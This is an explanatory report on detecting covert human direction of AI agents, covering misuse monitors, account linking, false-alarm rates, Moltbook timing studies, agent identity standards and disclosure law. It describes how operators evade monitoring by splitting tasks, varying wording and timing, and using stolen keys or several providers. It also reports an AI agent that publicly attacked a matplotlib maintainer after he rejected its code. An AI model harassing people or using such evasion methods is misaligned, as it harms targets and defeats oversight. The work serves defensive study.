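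A standard safety classifier that read one request at a time scored 0.60 on divided tasks. After training on examples of the same attack, it reached 0.76. Researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. The score rose only to 0.79 with the small classifier, but with a larger model it rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

Isak and Dressman proposed a method, also called Magnet, that tracks what a user has obtained rather than what the user has asked for. Experts first list the components of a known type of attack. For a fake newsroom, these might include invented reporters, rewritten articles and matching social media profiles. After each session, a model marks which components the assistant's output supplied, and the system adds them to the user's running list. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing. Once the list contains enough components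 of one attack, the system flags the user.

The researchers compared three detectors on 336 test cases. They reported how many attacks each one caught and how many of its flags were correct, but not how often it flagged harmless users. The last column shows an estimate of that rate, assuming half the cases were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Correct flags | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
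| Each session separately | 45% | 96% | 1.8% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72% | 95% | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75% | 95% | 3.6% |

The large gain comes from analyzing sessions together instead of one at a time. Magnet detected about five more attacks than the second detector, too few to show that its design is better. Magnet also can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed.

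The two studies differ on whether an operator can avoid detection by sending many harmless requests. Brown and colleagues found that adding such requests sharply increased false alarms for every classifier they tried, while Isak and Dressman found that harmless sessions made little difference. The studies used different designs and test data, so neither result settles the question. Both teams also assumed that the provider can trace all the requests to one user, which the use of 29 accounts is meant to prevent.

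### Grouping similar activity

A provider can look for similar work across all its accounts without knowing who owns them. Anthropic's Clio, an early example, extracts features such as the topic of each conversation, groups similar conversations and arranges the groups in a hierarchy (*Clio*, 2024). An analyst can start with a broad category such as writing assistance and move down to a specific one such as help with a dark comedy. If 29 accounts all request invented news in Bengali about the same party, their conversations should end up close together.

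*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes Clio's several layers of privacy protection. One model removes personal details when it extracts the features. The system drops groups with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users. Another model then grades each group's summary from 1 to 5 on how much private information it still contains.

The rule on small groups protects individuals, but it can also hide a covert director. If the minimum were 50 users, analysts would not see a group that contained only the 29 Bangladeshi accounts. Clio-style grouping is therefore better at finding a widespread pattern than at finding a single careful operator.

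Researchers have since moved from monitoring groups of users to monitoring individual ones. Brown and colleagues cite Clio as a recent defence that looks at groups, and present their own work as the first benchmark of defences that follow each user. Magnet is a later design that also follows each user. Anthropic has continued to study conversations in aggregate too. Its Transparency Hub, a page on its safety practices, lists six editions of an economic index drawn from millions of anonymised conversations, though this is labour market research, not a search for misuse.

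### Linking accounts

To act on a pattern, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together. Isak and Dressman suggest linking them by payment methods, device fingerprints (the technical characteristics of a user's device), login tokens and internet addresses, all of which are harder to vary than a username. If investigators can connect 20 of the 29 accounts, a flag on any one of those 20 exposes about 138 of the 200 tasks instead of seven.

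Two of the three operations in GTG-14021, the Chinese police and state security case, used the same exit point of a commercial VPN. Many unrelated customers can share such an address, so it would be weak evidence of a connection without the similar targets and official terminology. Working habits can be more distinctive. The Bangladeshi operator's program requested the same fixed batch each time and would do the same from a new account. Anthropic says it has built detections around this behaviour because it expects him to return.

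A link to a covert operation is a good reason to investigate an account, but it doesn't show that the account was used in the operation. In GTG-27005, a small Russian team used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones. Anthropic connected nine accounts with the team, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

### Ten thousand false flags

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if covert operations are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to covert operations. A detector that catches 99% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 990 covert accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged account in eleven belongs to a covert operation.

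| False-alarm rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Reviewing the flags in the second row would take about 5,500 hours at half an hour per account. If there were only 100 covert accounts, the review would take almost as long, and about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

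The experiments on divided tasks had false-alarm rates far higher than 0.1%. The 10% that Pramod and colleagues allowed would mean flagging a million innocent accounts, and the 3.6% estimated for Magnet would mean flagging about 360,000. Rates on ordinary customers could be lower, because both tests included harmless examples that were difficult to classify. Some of Isak and Dressman's were failed attacks, which a provider might want flagged. Still, neither study shows that its monitor could run on a whole customer base without much further checking.

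A second check that keeps 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones would leave about 940 covert accounts and 100 innocent ones. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Both a small classifier and a large model may flag a professional penetration tester as a hacker, because neither has access to the client's contract.

### Investigations, bans and warnings

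Human investigators can use evidence from outside the conversation. In GTG-34001, the Iranian case, they compared what users had said about their jobs with branding on the documents those users produced and with public information about the people involved. For GTG-1002, Anthropic took ten days to establish the extent of the campaign and used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Like the director, though on a smaller scale, its investigators had to rely on an agent's account of more material than they could read.

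Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them. This stops some of the harm early, but it may also alert the operators while investigators are still looking for the rest. A banned person can also open a new account or move to another provider. For example, OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan political posts concerned someone who had apparently returned to its platform after an earlier ban.

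Victims often need to be told too, because a stolen password can still work after the attacker's account is closed. Anthropic notified organisations affected by GTG-1002 where it considered this appropriate, and contacted victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. Companies have security teams that can act on such a warning, but it is less clear who warns an individual. Anthropic's description of GTG-84006 doesn't mention notifying the Iranian activist or the contacts who thought they were talking to him.

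### How the published cases came to light

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report came to its attention in several ways:

| How Anthropic found the operation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Internal detections | GTG-84005 (Malaysia), GTG-24015 (Russian state media) |
| Its own investigations | GTG-54002 (French agency), GTG-34001 (Iran), GTG-54006 (Bangladesh), GTG-84006 (MEK), GTG-84002 (UAE) |
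| A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner | GTG-04001 (Central African Republic) |
| A tip from OpenAI | GTG-54004 (Kenya) |

Anthropic doesn't explain the difference between the first two categories or name the tools it used, so the table can't show whether most detections came from classifiers, grouping or an investigator's hunch. The table also leaves out operations that nobody found, so Anthropic may find fewer than seven out of nine operations by itself.

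The two cases that came from outside tips are more informative, because they show that Anthropic's own monitoring had missed something or at least had not yet led to a case. A provider could estimate how much its monitoring catches from the share of outside tips that concern operations it already knows about. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the provider had already found 15 of them, it would be catching roughly three-quarters of the operations that outsiders can notice. Anthropic doesn't give this figure.

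Outsiders also find operations through evidence that a provider never sees. Journalists traced the emails to the Southern California air board through the advocacy company that sent them, without help from an AI provider.

Companies and investigators can share what they find. In the French agency's case, Anthropic gave other companies a technical identifier that linked the supposedly independent sites to one account. A social network can use this identifier to look for matching profiles, while the conversations with Claude remain private. Anthropic also helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for such exchanges. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with organisations beyond its members. This could help smaller providers and outside investigators, but the announcement does not show that anyone has caught an operation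 this way.

### What a provider can't see

Stolen keys make it harder to track a user, because the activity appears under somebody else's name. The hacker behind GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate spent about three weeks using a key stolen from one victim, partly to attack other organisations. Anthropic notes that attackers can resell such keys, which also give them free computing and cover. A sudden change in a customer's activity might reveal the theft, but not if the attacker mixes small amounts of work into the normal traffic of many customers. The provider also has to stop the attacker without punishing the company that lost the key.

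Resellers make the records even harder to interpret. Fraudulent resellers buy stolen keys and use each one until it runs out or stops working. Several unrelated people may therefore look like one customer, and one person's project may be spread across several keys. A system such as Magnet could then mistake harmless requests from unrelated people for parts of one attack, and miss a real attack whose parts were sent through different accounts.

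Openly downloadable models can run without any provider, as in the finished surveillance system in Mali. In GTG-17002, a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build military targeting software also connected that software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher's account, but the other model would keep working.

An operator can also divide the work among providers. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write image descriptions. Claude could not produce the images, so he probably gave the descriptions to another company's model. Anthropic could see the false stories but not the finished images, and the other company may have received only the image descriptions. Neither company would have seen the whole campaign, even if it had monitored its own users perfectly.

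Once content or software leaves a provider's systems, the provider usually learns what happened to it only from public sources or from the operators themselves. In the GTG-87001 case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets. The group divided the work among sessions and assigned separate Claude instances to coding, research and review. Anthropic learned about a field test because the group came back within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. If it had succeeded, the group might have had no reason to return. By the time of the ban, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

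### The privacy objection

In the earlier example, the provider has to monitor 9,999,000 other accounts to find 1,000 covert ones. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They created conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful request and did nothing further. With most of the models tested, monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations. A novelist or a researcher on extremism who made a similar request could therefore end up under review even if the agent refused it.

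Following users across sessions makes the objection stronger, because the provider has to keep a history. Under Anthropic's terms, customer content is confidential. For eligible outside evaluations of its models, the company also uses a setting that prevents it from storing the content. Such a setting protects the customer, but it also means an investigator can't go back and read the content. A dissident who uses an AI assistant to translate protest material may have good reason to want this setting, since a government could demand any stored records.

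Defenders of monitoring can reply that people need to read very little of the text. Clio shows analysts groups rather than individuals, and Magnet needs to keep only a list of components for each user. But both systems still have to process the original conversations, and an investigator must eventually identify an account to ban it. A stored note that someone has five of the eight components of a phishing attack could also be very damaging if wrong. Researchers don't take Clio's protections for granted, and *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from such a system.

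A better reply is that covert operations invade other people's privacy. Neither the Iranian activist whom an agent impersonated nor the ten people named for police action in China had agreed to a provider's terms. Protecting people like them justifies closely examining an account with several independent warning signs. It is a weaker reason to keep every customer's full history, because nearly all of that history has nothing to do with them.

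When AI companies share information, a customer falsely accused by one company could lose access to all of them. The risk depends on what the companies share. The address of a fake news site reveals little about anyone except its operator, and the recipient can check it. A customer's name with the label "suspected influence operation" is much harder to check, and the customer may never find out that the label exists.

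## How outsiders can tell that agents share a human director

Journalists, researchers and the people an operation targets usually can't read an agent's instructions or look up who pays for it. They have to work from public evidence, such as the time of a post, its wording or the registration date of a website. This evidence can help show whether several agents are under common control and, separately, whether a person is currently steering them.

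Whether agents are under common control and how closely a person steers them are separate questions. The thirteen agents that collected documents for GTG-10007 were under common control, but nobody was at the keyboard while they ran. Someone who dictates every message to a single agent is steering it closely, but there are no other accounts to link it to. An outsider can answer both questions without learning the director's name.

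### Linking accounts to one another

Researchers look for similarities that independent accounts would rarely share by chance. In GTG-54002, the French agency's fake newsrooms published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. If five independent sites each covered a story at a random moment in a 12-hour day, the chance that all five would publish within three minutes of one another is about 5 × (3/720)⁴, or 1 in 660 million.

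Real news sites don't publish at random, however, and unrelated ones may rewrite the same news agency story at the same time. A fairer comparison is with other sites that use the same news feed, and a match means more if the story didn't come from a feed at all. The other common clues can have innocent explanations too:

| Shared feature | Why it may indicate common control | Why unrelated accounts may share it |
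|---|---|---|
| Timing | One program may post for all of them | The same news feed, event or default schedule |
| Wording | One set of instructions may have produced it | The same model, template or press release |
| Infrastructure | One customer may pay for the servers | A popular host, VPN or website builder |
| Creation dates | One person may have set them up as a batch | A new product or a wave of publicity |

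Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered there within 72 hours, so a shared creation date is very weak evidence of a shared director. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57.2% of about a million posts contained the same kind of structured text, which agents used to trade tokens under a scheme called mbc-20. Anyone could copy the format, so it doesn't show that one person ran the accounts.

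Clues are stronger in combination, unless a single innocent cause could explain them all. In the French agency's case, a shared news feed could explain the matching times and wording, but not why supposedly separate newsrooms registered their domains within weeks of one another and could be traced to a single account.

### When the agents vary their wording

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to weaken these methods by varying each persona's wording and posting rhythm. They suggest that platforms also watch for accounts that change their position at the same time. For example, thirty accounts might oppose a wind farm in thirty different styles, but all switch from complaining about noise to complaining about dead birds on the same afternoon. Real campaigners who read the same newsletter might do this too. Schroeder and colleagues did not test a detector against agents that vary their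 style this way, so they can't say how much accuracy detectors would lose.

Li's data provide a partial test, because they include four accounts linked by the timing of their comments. The four wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those Li had collected in the first ten days. On 877 posts, two or more of them commented, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Rewording the comments would not have hidden these gaps. Almost all the comments with a usable timestamp date from 5 February. Li concluded that one person ran all four accounts with a script, which is a reasonable inference, though Li did not identify the person.

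But the gaps would have been easy to change. After 5 February, the four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%, and Li found new operations that a detector tuned to 12-second gaps would have missed, because they sent comments less than a second apart or at three-second intervals.

The connections between accounts may be harder to disguise. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, 82 to 96% of the campaign agents' re-shares were of one another's posts. A director could tell the agents to spread their re-shares more widely, but then they would promote the campaign less. A convincing test of detection through re-shares would need a director who deliberately varies the agents' behaviour. It would also need many genuine users to hide the agents among, because real supporters of a cause also share one another's posts.

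### Measuring how regularly an agent posts

Li mainly asked whether people were steering the agents on Moltbook. Agents there had written about being conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete, and many observers took this as evidence of what AI systems do on their own. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent on a regular schedule called a heartbeat. Li says they checked Moltbook every four hours or more. A person can also prompt an agent at any time, which should make its posts less regular.

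Li measured regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.63 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.16. Another agent, which posts at intervals of 0.5, 9, 1, 0.5 and 9 hours, has the same mean but a standard deviation of 4.09 hours, so its coefficient is 1.02.

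Li classified agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. An early version of the study, dated 7 February 2026, covered 91,792 posts. The later version covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Early version (7,807 agents) | Later version (9,838 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
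| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The last column covers only agents with at least five posts, because the method needs several intervals. The human-influenced group therefore contains about 5,400 agents, just under 10% of the 55,932.

The shares also depend on when and for how long a researcher watches. When Li analyzed shorter windows, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% to 47.9%. Li notes that a longer window tends to lower this share by revealing more irregularity. Some of the increase in the human-influenced share between the two versions may therefore come from the extra days of data rather than from more human prompting.

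Li also traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each. Three of these agents were irregular, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify. None was classified as autonomous, which Li considers strong evidence that people were behind the viral posts. But only 15.3% of all the classified agents were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time.

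Li also cites more direct evidence of human involvement. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The security firm Wiz found an unsecured Moltbook database in which about 17,000 human accounts operated a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Such ownership records are far better evidence of common control than timing, but outsiders saw these only because of a security failure.

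### The shutdown test

Li had no confirmed examples of agents that a person was or wasn't steering, so could not measure how often the method was right. Li instead checked it against an outage, when Moltbook went offline after the security breach and reset every agent's access. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that irregular agents had people behind them.

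The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% elsewhere in the paper. It appears to be left over from the early version, in which 2,877 of 7,807 agents, or 36.85%, were irregular. Both versions report the same test statistic for the comparison, so Li probably didn't repeat it with the larger dataset. Using 54.8% would shrink the gap from about 51 percentage points to 33, but that comparison would mix figures from different datasets.

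A more serious problem is that every agent needed a person to restore its access. An owner who did so within six hours was probably paying close attention, but may then have left the agent to run on its usual schedule. The test may therefore identify attentive owners rather than those who were steering their agents.

The outage could even have created the irregularity. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, with ten intervals before the outage and ten after it. If the calculation includes a 44-hour gap for the outage, the agent's coefficient rises from 0 to 1.44, well into the human-influenced range. Agents that joined after the restart have no such gap. Unless Li excluded the outage from the intervals, many returning agents would have counted as irregular however regularly they posted.

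The dates of the outage are also uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times (31 January and 3 February) are about 68 hours apart. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes Moltbook posts from 1 and 2 February, when the site was offline by Li's dates. Li's own counts include 101 comments on 2 February from the four linked accounts. If agents were already posting then, the agents Li counted as the first to return may not have been first.

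The content of the posts doesn't support the classification either. In the early version, irregular agents wrote more promotional material and more often belonged to Twitter accounts with no followers. In the later version, Li found no significant association between timing and content. The results may differ partly because the early version scored posts with a language model, while the later one had to rely on keywords and similar patterns for the larger dataset.

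Even the number of posts is hard to reconcile with other research. Li describes the collection as complete up to 10 February, but Feng and colleagues count 356,389 token-trading posts on 9 February alone. Li finished the study in under three weeks, relied extensively on AI tools for the analysis and warned that errors might remain. The study is best read as a proposed method and a first attempt at using it.

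### Machines with irregular timing

Later research on Moltbook found many agents that were irregular and plainly automated. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of a 40-day period and classified 99 of them as irregular. The busiest agent had performed 58,995 actions, with a median of 0.012 seconds between them.

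Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, looked only at very active agents and set the threshold for irregular timing at 0.7 instead of 1.0, so their study wasn't a direct repeat of Li's. But their result shows why a high coefficient can't be taken as a sign of a human. Many of the agents worked in bursts. If an agent wakes every four hours and sends five messages one second apart, it has four intervals of one second for every interval of about four hours. Its coefficient is about 2.0, even though it follows its schedule perfectly.

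In a reply to Li, Lewis lists other causes of irregular timing. An agent may answer when another agent mentions it, or try again after reaching a usage limit. Its owner's laptop may shut down. An agent can also check the site without posting. If it checks every four hours and posts at random on half of those checks, its coefficient will be about 0.71, which puts it in Li's mixed group even if nobody prompts it.

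The platform can also change the timing of an agent's activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' behaviour shifted immediately when Moltbook added firm limits to the instruction files that agents download. An outsider who saw only the timing might mistake such a change for an owner stepping in.

Lewis concludes that regular timing can prove automation, but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person. Very fast posting can also prove automation. For example, an agent called eudaemon_0 posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart. Patterns like this rule out a person typing each comment. Lewis argues that they also rule out human puppeteering, but someone could have ordered the whole batch a few minutes earlier.

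Automation doesn't rule out a human director, since an agent on a fixed schedule could stay in Li's autonomous group for months while promoting exactly what its owner wants. Timing may help show when a person intervened, but not whose goals the agent serves.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Timing statistics are of little use when an agent does a single harmful thing. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that only human contributors could work on that issue.

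The agent, which also went by MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping". The agent had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

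Outsiders could establish part of the story from public evidence. The account had answered the rejection with a link to the blog post, which connected the account to the post. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the proposed change was clearly AI-generated. He also noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, which suggested OpenClaw, whose users and agents often use crustacean symbols. Anyone can add emoji to a profile, so this evidence was circumstantial, but the operator later confirmed that the agent ran on OpenClaw.

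The same evidence did not show who was responsible. The agent remained active on GitHub, but nobody claimed it. It was also unclear whether the agent had acted alone, since a person could have written the post or told the agent to write it. 404 Media called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent".

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine, gave it its own accounts and rotated between several AI models. If the models belonged to different companies, no single provider had a full record of what the agent did. He described the project as a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, and he apologised to Shambaugh, The Decoder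 reports.

The main question, whether a human ordered the attack, therefore rests on the word of an unnamed person who would have an obvious reason to deny it. Shambaugh's first post about the incident, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, calls it a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". That description fits only if nobody told the agent to attack him. The agent's instruction files, the logs on the virtual machine and the model providers' records could probably settle the question, but outsiders can't demand them from someone they can't identify.

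A website can partly protect itself without knowing who runs an agent. Lewis describes an agent called Tom that wrote Wikipedia articles. Editors asked whether a human was behind it, and who, and Tom is now blocked from editing. But a blocked agent's operator can start again under another name. In Shambaugh's case, he received an apology only because the operator chose to come forward.

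## Tying an agent to an accountable person: identity, disclosure and liability

The person whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh came forward and apologized to him, but anonymously. A driver who leaves the scene of an accident is easier to identify, because a witness can note the license plate and the police can look up the owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for agents, called *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only under agreed conditions, as internet providers do with subscriber details in criminal investigations.

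Chan and colleagues also discuss *agent IDs*, which identify one running copy of an agent. The model's name is not enough, since thousands of customers may use the same model. An agent ID could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them. If an orchestrator split a harmful job among twenty sub-agents that each visited a different website, the websites could trace the visits to the same orchestrator. Ordinary login tokens can't show this, because each one works for a single service.

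### One permission, from the manager to a website

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on two related standards that most people already use. When someone signs in to a website with a Google account, Google confirms their identity through OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets people give an app limited access to an account, such as permission to read a calendar, without sharing a password.

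Suppose the manager at the furniture company wants agents to send enquiries to Polish retailers. The manager first signs in with an identity provider, which issues a token that confirms who the manager is. The manager then registers the orchestrator, which gets its own token that describes it. Finally, the manager signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and sets out what the orchestrator may do. It can also contain an expiry date, a way to cancel it and an address for activity logs.

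The orchestrator then gives a sub-agent a narrower permission:

| | Manager to orchestrator | Orchestrator to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent may contact | Ten Polish retailers | Two retailers in Kraków |
| How | Email or contact form | Contact form only |
| Spending | None | None |
| Expiry | Friday evening | 6 p.m. today |

When the sub-agent reaches a retailer's website, it presents the whole chain. The website checks that the signatures are genuine, that neither permission has expired or been cancelled, and that the second is no broader than the first. If the sub-agent then tries to order a chair, the website refuses. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the standard, would require checking the entire chain and reducing the permission at every step. It also recommends time limits and would let services cap the length of a chain.

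Checking each link separately doesn't enforce a limit on the total, since each of five sub-agents could receive the manager's full allowance of ten retailers. The orchestrator would have to give each sub-agent an allowance of two, or a central service would have to count all the messages.

The limits also have to be in a form that software can compare. South and colleagues note that a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a model translate the manager's wishes into exact rules about accounts, files and web addresses, which the manager then approves. They acknowledge that people may miss errors in long rules, and that people who receive too many approval requests start granting them without reading them.

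### How much of this existed by 2026

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found that most of the parts needed to link an agent to an accountable person existed, but did not yet form a complete chain. OAuth handles a single handover of permission well. Newer "on-behalf-of" tokens list the user and the agent separately, so a website can tell that an agent is acting for someone. But when one agent delegates to a second, and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every website along the way trace the permission back to a person.

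One reason is that no format for such a chain is widely used. Another is that websites have no shared vocabulary for permissions. "Read access" might include downloads on one site but not on another, so software can't reliably tell whether a new permission is narrower than the last.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, was discussing a draft that would bind an agent to its human or corporate owner and keep an auditable record of each delegation. But in April 2026 the draft was still an individual submission to a working group, and its security section had not been written.

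The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at a similarly early stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity that named five areas for work, including authentication and records that stop people from later denying an action, but gave no instructions for building anything. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a separate initiative on agent standards the same month. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a later legal paper, still classes the work of Chan, South and their colleagues as academic proposals.

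Many companies are far from having even the simple version. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If five employees' agents share a key, the log shows only the company. Even an honest employer might then be unable to tell which employee had directed an agent, let alone prove it to an outsider.

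### Where the proof fails

A chain of valid signatures leads to whoever signed first, who may not be the one directing the agent. In the earlier example of the mining company and its communications agency, an agency employee could sign every permission under their real name. The signatures would correctly show a website that an identified person had authorised the agent, but the mining company would still be hidden.

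Stronger identity checks don't solve this. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) notes that having a cryptographic key doesn't prove who operates an agent or what code it runs, and proposes using biometric checks to tie agents to their operators. These checks would make it harder for a thief to use the employee's key, but the employee would still pass them while working for the hidden client.

Credentials may even attract people who have something to hide. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A seller of fake newsrooms would likewise have a good commercial reason to get a verified identity early.

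Stolen credentials are a separate problem. GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacker, relied entirely on stolen access keys, which work for anyone who has them. The IETF draft would use tokens that require a fresh signature for each request, so a copied token is useless without the owner's private key. An attacker who controls the owner's computer may still be able to produce the signatures, though short expiry times would limit the damage.

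The system also works badly if few people use it. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website, and 10 of them work for covert directors and never show credentials. What the website can infer from missing credentials depends on the other 990:

| Share of honest agents with credentials | Honest agents without them | Chance that an agent without credentials is covert |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990 | 1% |
| 60% | 396 | 2.5% |
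| 90% | 99 | 9% |
| 99% | about 10 | about 50% |

At 60% adoption, a website that turned away every agent without credentials would reject 396 honest agents to stop 10 dishonest ones. Few businesses would do that voluntarily. Chan and colleagues expect large platforms to drive adoption, because they already lose money to people with many fake identities. They mention someone who made millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. But a platform that requires credentials from agents must still recognise agents that claim to be human, and the usual puzzles for telling agents from humans are unreliable.

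The most serious objection to identity binding is that many people have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that it could expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. An intermediary that keeps names confidential helps only if it can resist a government that wants them. South and colleagues add that an identity provider could record every service a person's agents visit.

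They suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that reveal only one fact, such as that a verified person is responsible. This protects the whistleblower but weakens the best feature of agent IDs, because an outsider can't link a director's agents on a social network to those on a news site if the pseudonyms differ. A platform could require each person to use the same pseudonym for all their agents on its site. That would expose one person with 300 accounts there, but not a campaign spread over 70 websites.

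### Disclosing the machine or the director

A fake local newsroom could put "written by AI" under each article without revealing who paid for it. Laws on AI transparency mostly require this kind of label. Laws on foreign influence, lobbying and political advertising are more useful for exposing whoever directs the agents, but they are older or narrower and were written mostly with human intermediaries in mind.

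| Law | What triggers it | Must someone name the director? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | Political, publicity or lobbying work in the US for a foreign principal | Yes | In force since 1938, with criminal enforcement narrowed in 2025 |
| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | Direction by a foreign power to influence UK politics; for Russia and Iran, almost any directed activity | Yes | In force since July 2025 |
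| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Paid contacts with federal officials, above thresholds of time and money | Yes, the client | In force since 1996 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact directly with people, and some published AI content | No | In application since August 2026 |
| EU political advertising regulation | Paid or organised messages by political actors, or designed to influence votes or legislation | Yes, the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls it | In full application since October 2025 |
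| US and EU trade-secret law | Obtaining a secret by improper means | No, but a lawsuit may reveal it | In force |
| US and UK computer-crime law | Intentional access without permission | No, but an investigation may reveal it | In force |

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of a system, not the person directing it, to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Another paragraph covers users who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is artificial, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. An agency that ran fake newsrooms today would therefore need either a label or a responsible editor, who couldn't be an invented reporter, but neither the label nor the editor would identify the agency's client.

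California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator can comply by clearly stating that the account is a bot, without saying who runs it.

The EU's political advertising rules come much closer to identifying the person who directs the agents. An advertisement must name its sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor, even if agents write or distribute the message. But the rules exempt personal opinions, which is what a fake citizen appears to be expressing. Publishers also have to rely heavily on what sponsors declare. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU around the time the rules took effect, so a covert campaign there may now have more reason to use unpaid personas than advertisements.

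### How agents change the older disclosure rules

In foreign-agent law, "agent" means a person or organisation, so an AI agent can't register, and the duty to do so falls on whoever operates it for the foreign principal. If a foreign ministry hires a London public relations firm to run thirty personas, the firm must register even if AI systems write the posts. The British scheme expressly includes people who arrange for others to do the work. It also covers public messages unless it is reasonably clear that a foreign power is behind them, so disguising the source brings a message within the scheme.

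If the ministry drops the firm and has its own staff run the personas from abroad, there may be nobody in Britain who has to register. Registration works through intermediaries, and AI agents make some of them unnecessary, which is probably the largest effect of agents on disclosure law. Other offences could still apply, such as foreign interference under the UK's National Security Act 2023, but prosecutors would have to find out who was running the personas.

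The laws also have geographic limits. The UAE-linked operation targeted the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva and members of the European Parliament, so neither the American nor the British scheme would clearly have covered those parts of it. In the United States, the Attorney General told prosecutors in February 2025 to reserve criminal charges under the registration act for conduct that resembles traditional espionage. Civil enforcement remains possible, but propagandists face less legal risk than the text of the statute suggests.

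Lobbying disclosure in the United States has a different gap, because it depends partly on how an individual spends their time. A consultant generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend on a client over three months. Suppose a consultant works 100 hours for a client, 30 of them on lobbying. If agents do the work that took 20 of those 30 hours, the consultant spends 10 of 80 hours on lobbying, or 12.5%, and may fall below the threshold while sending just as many messages.

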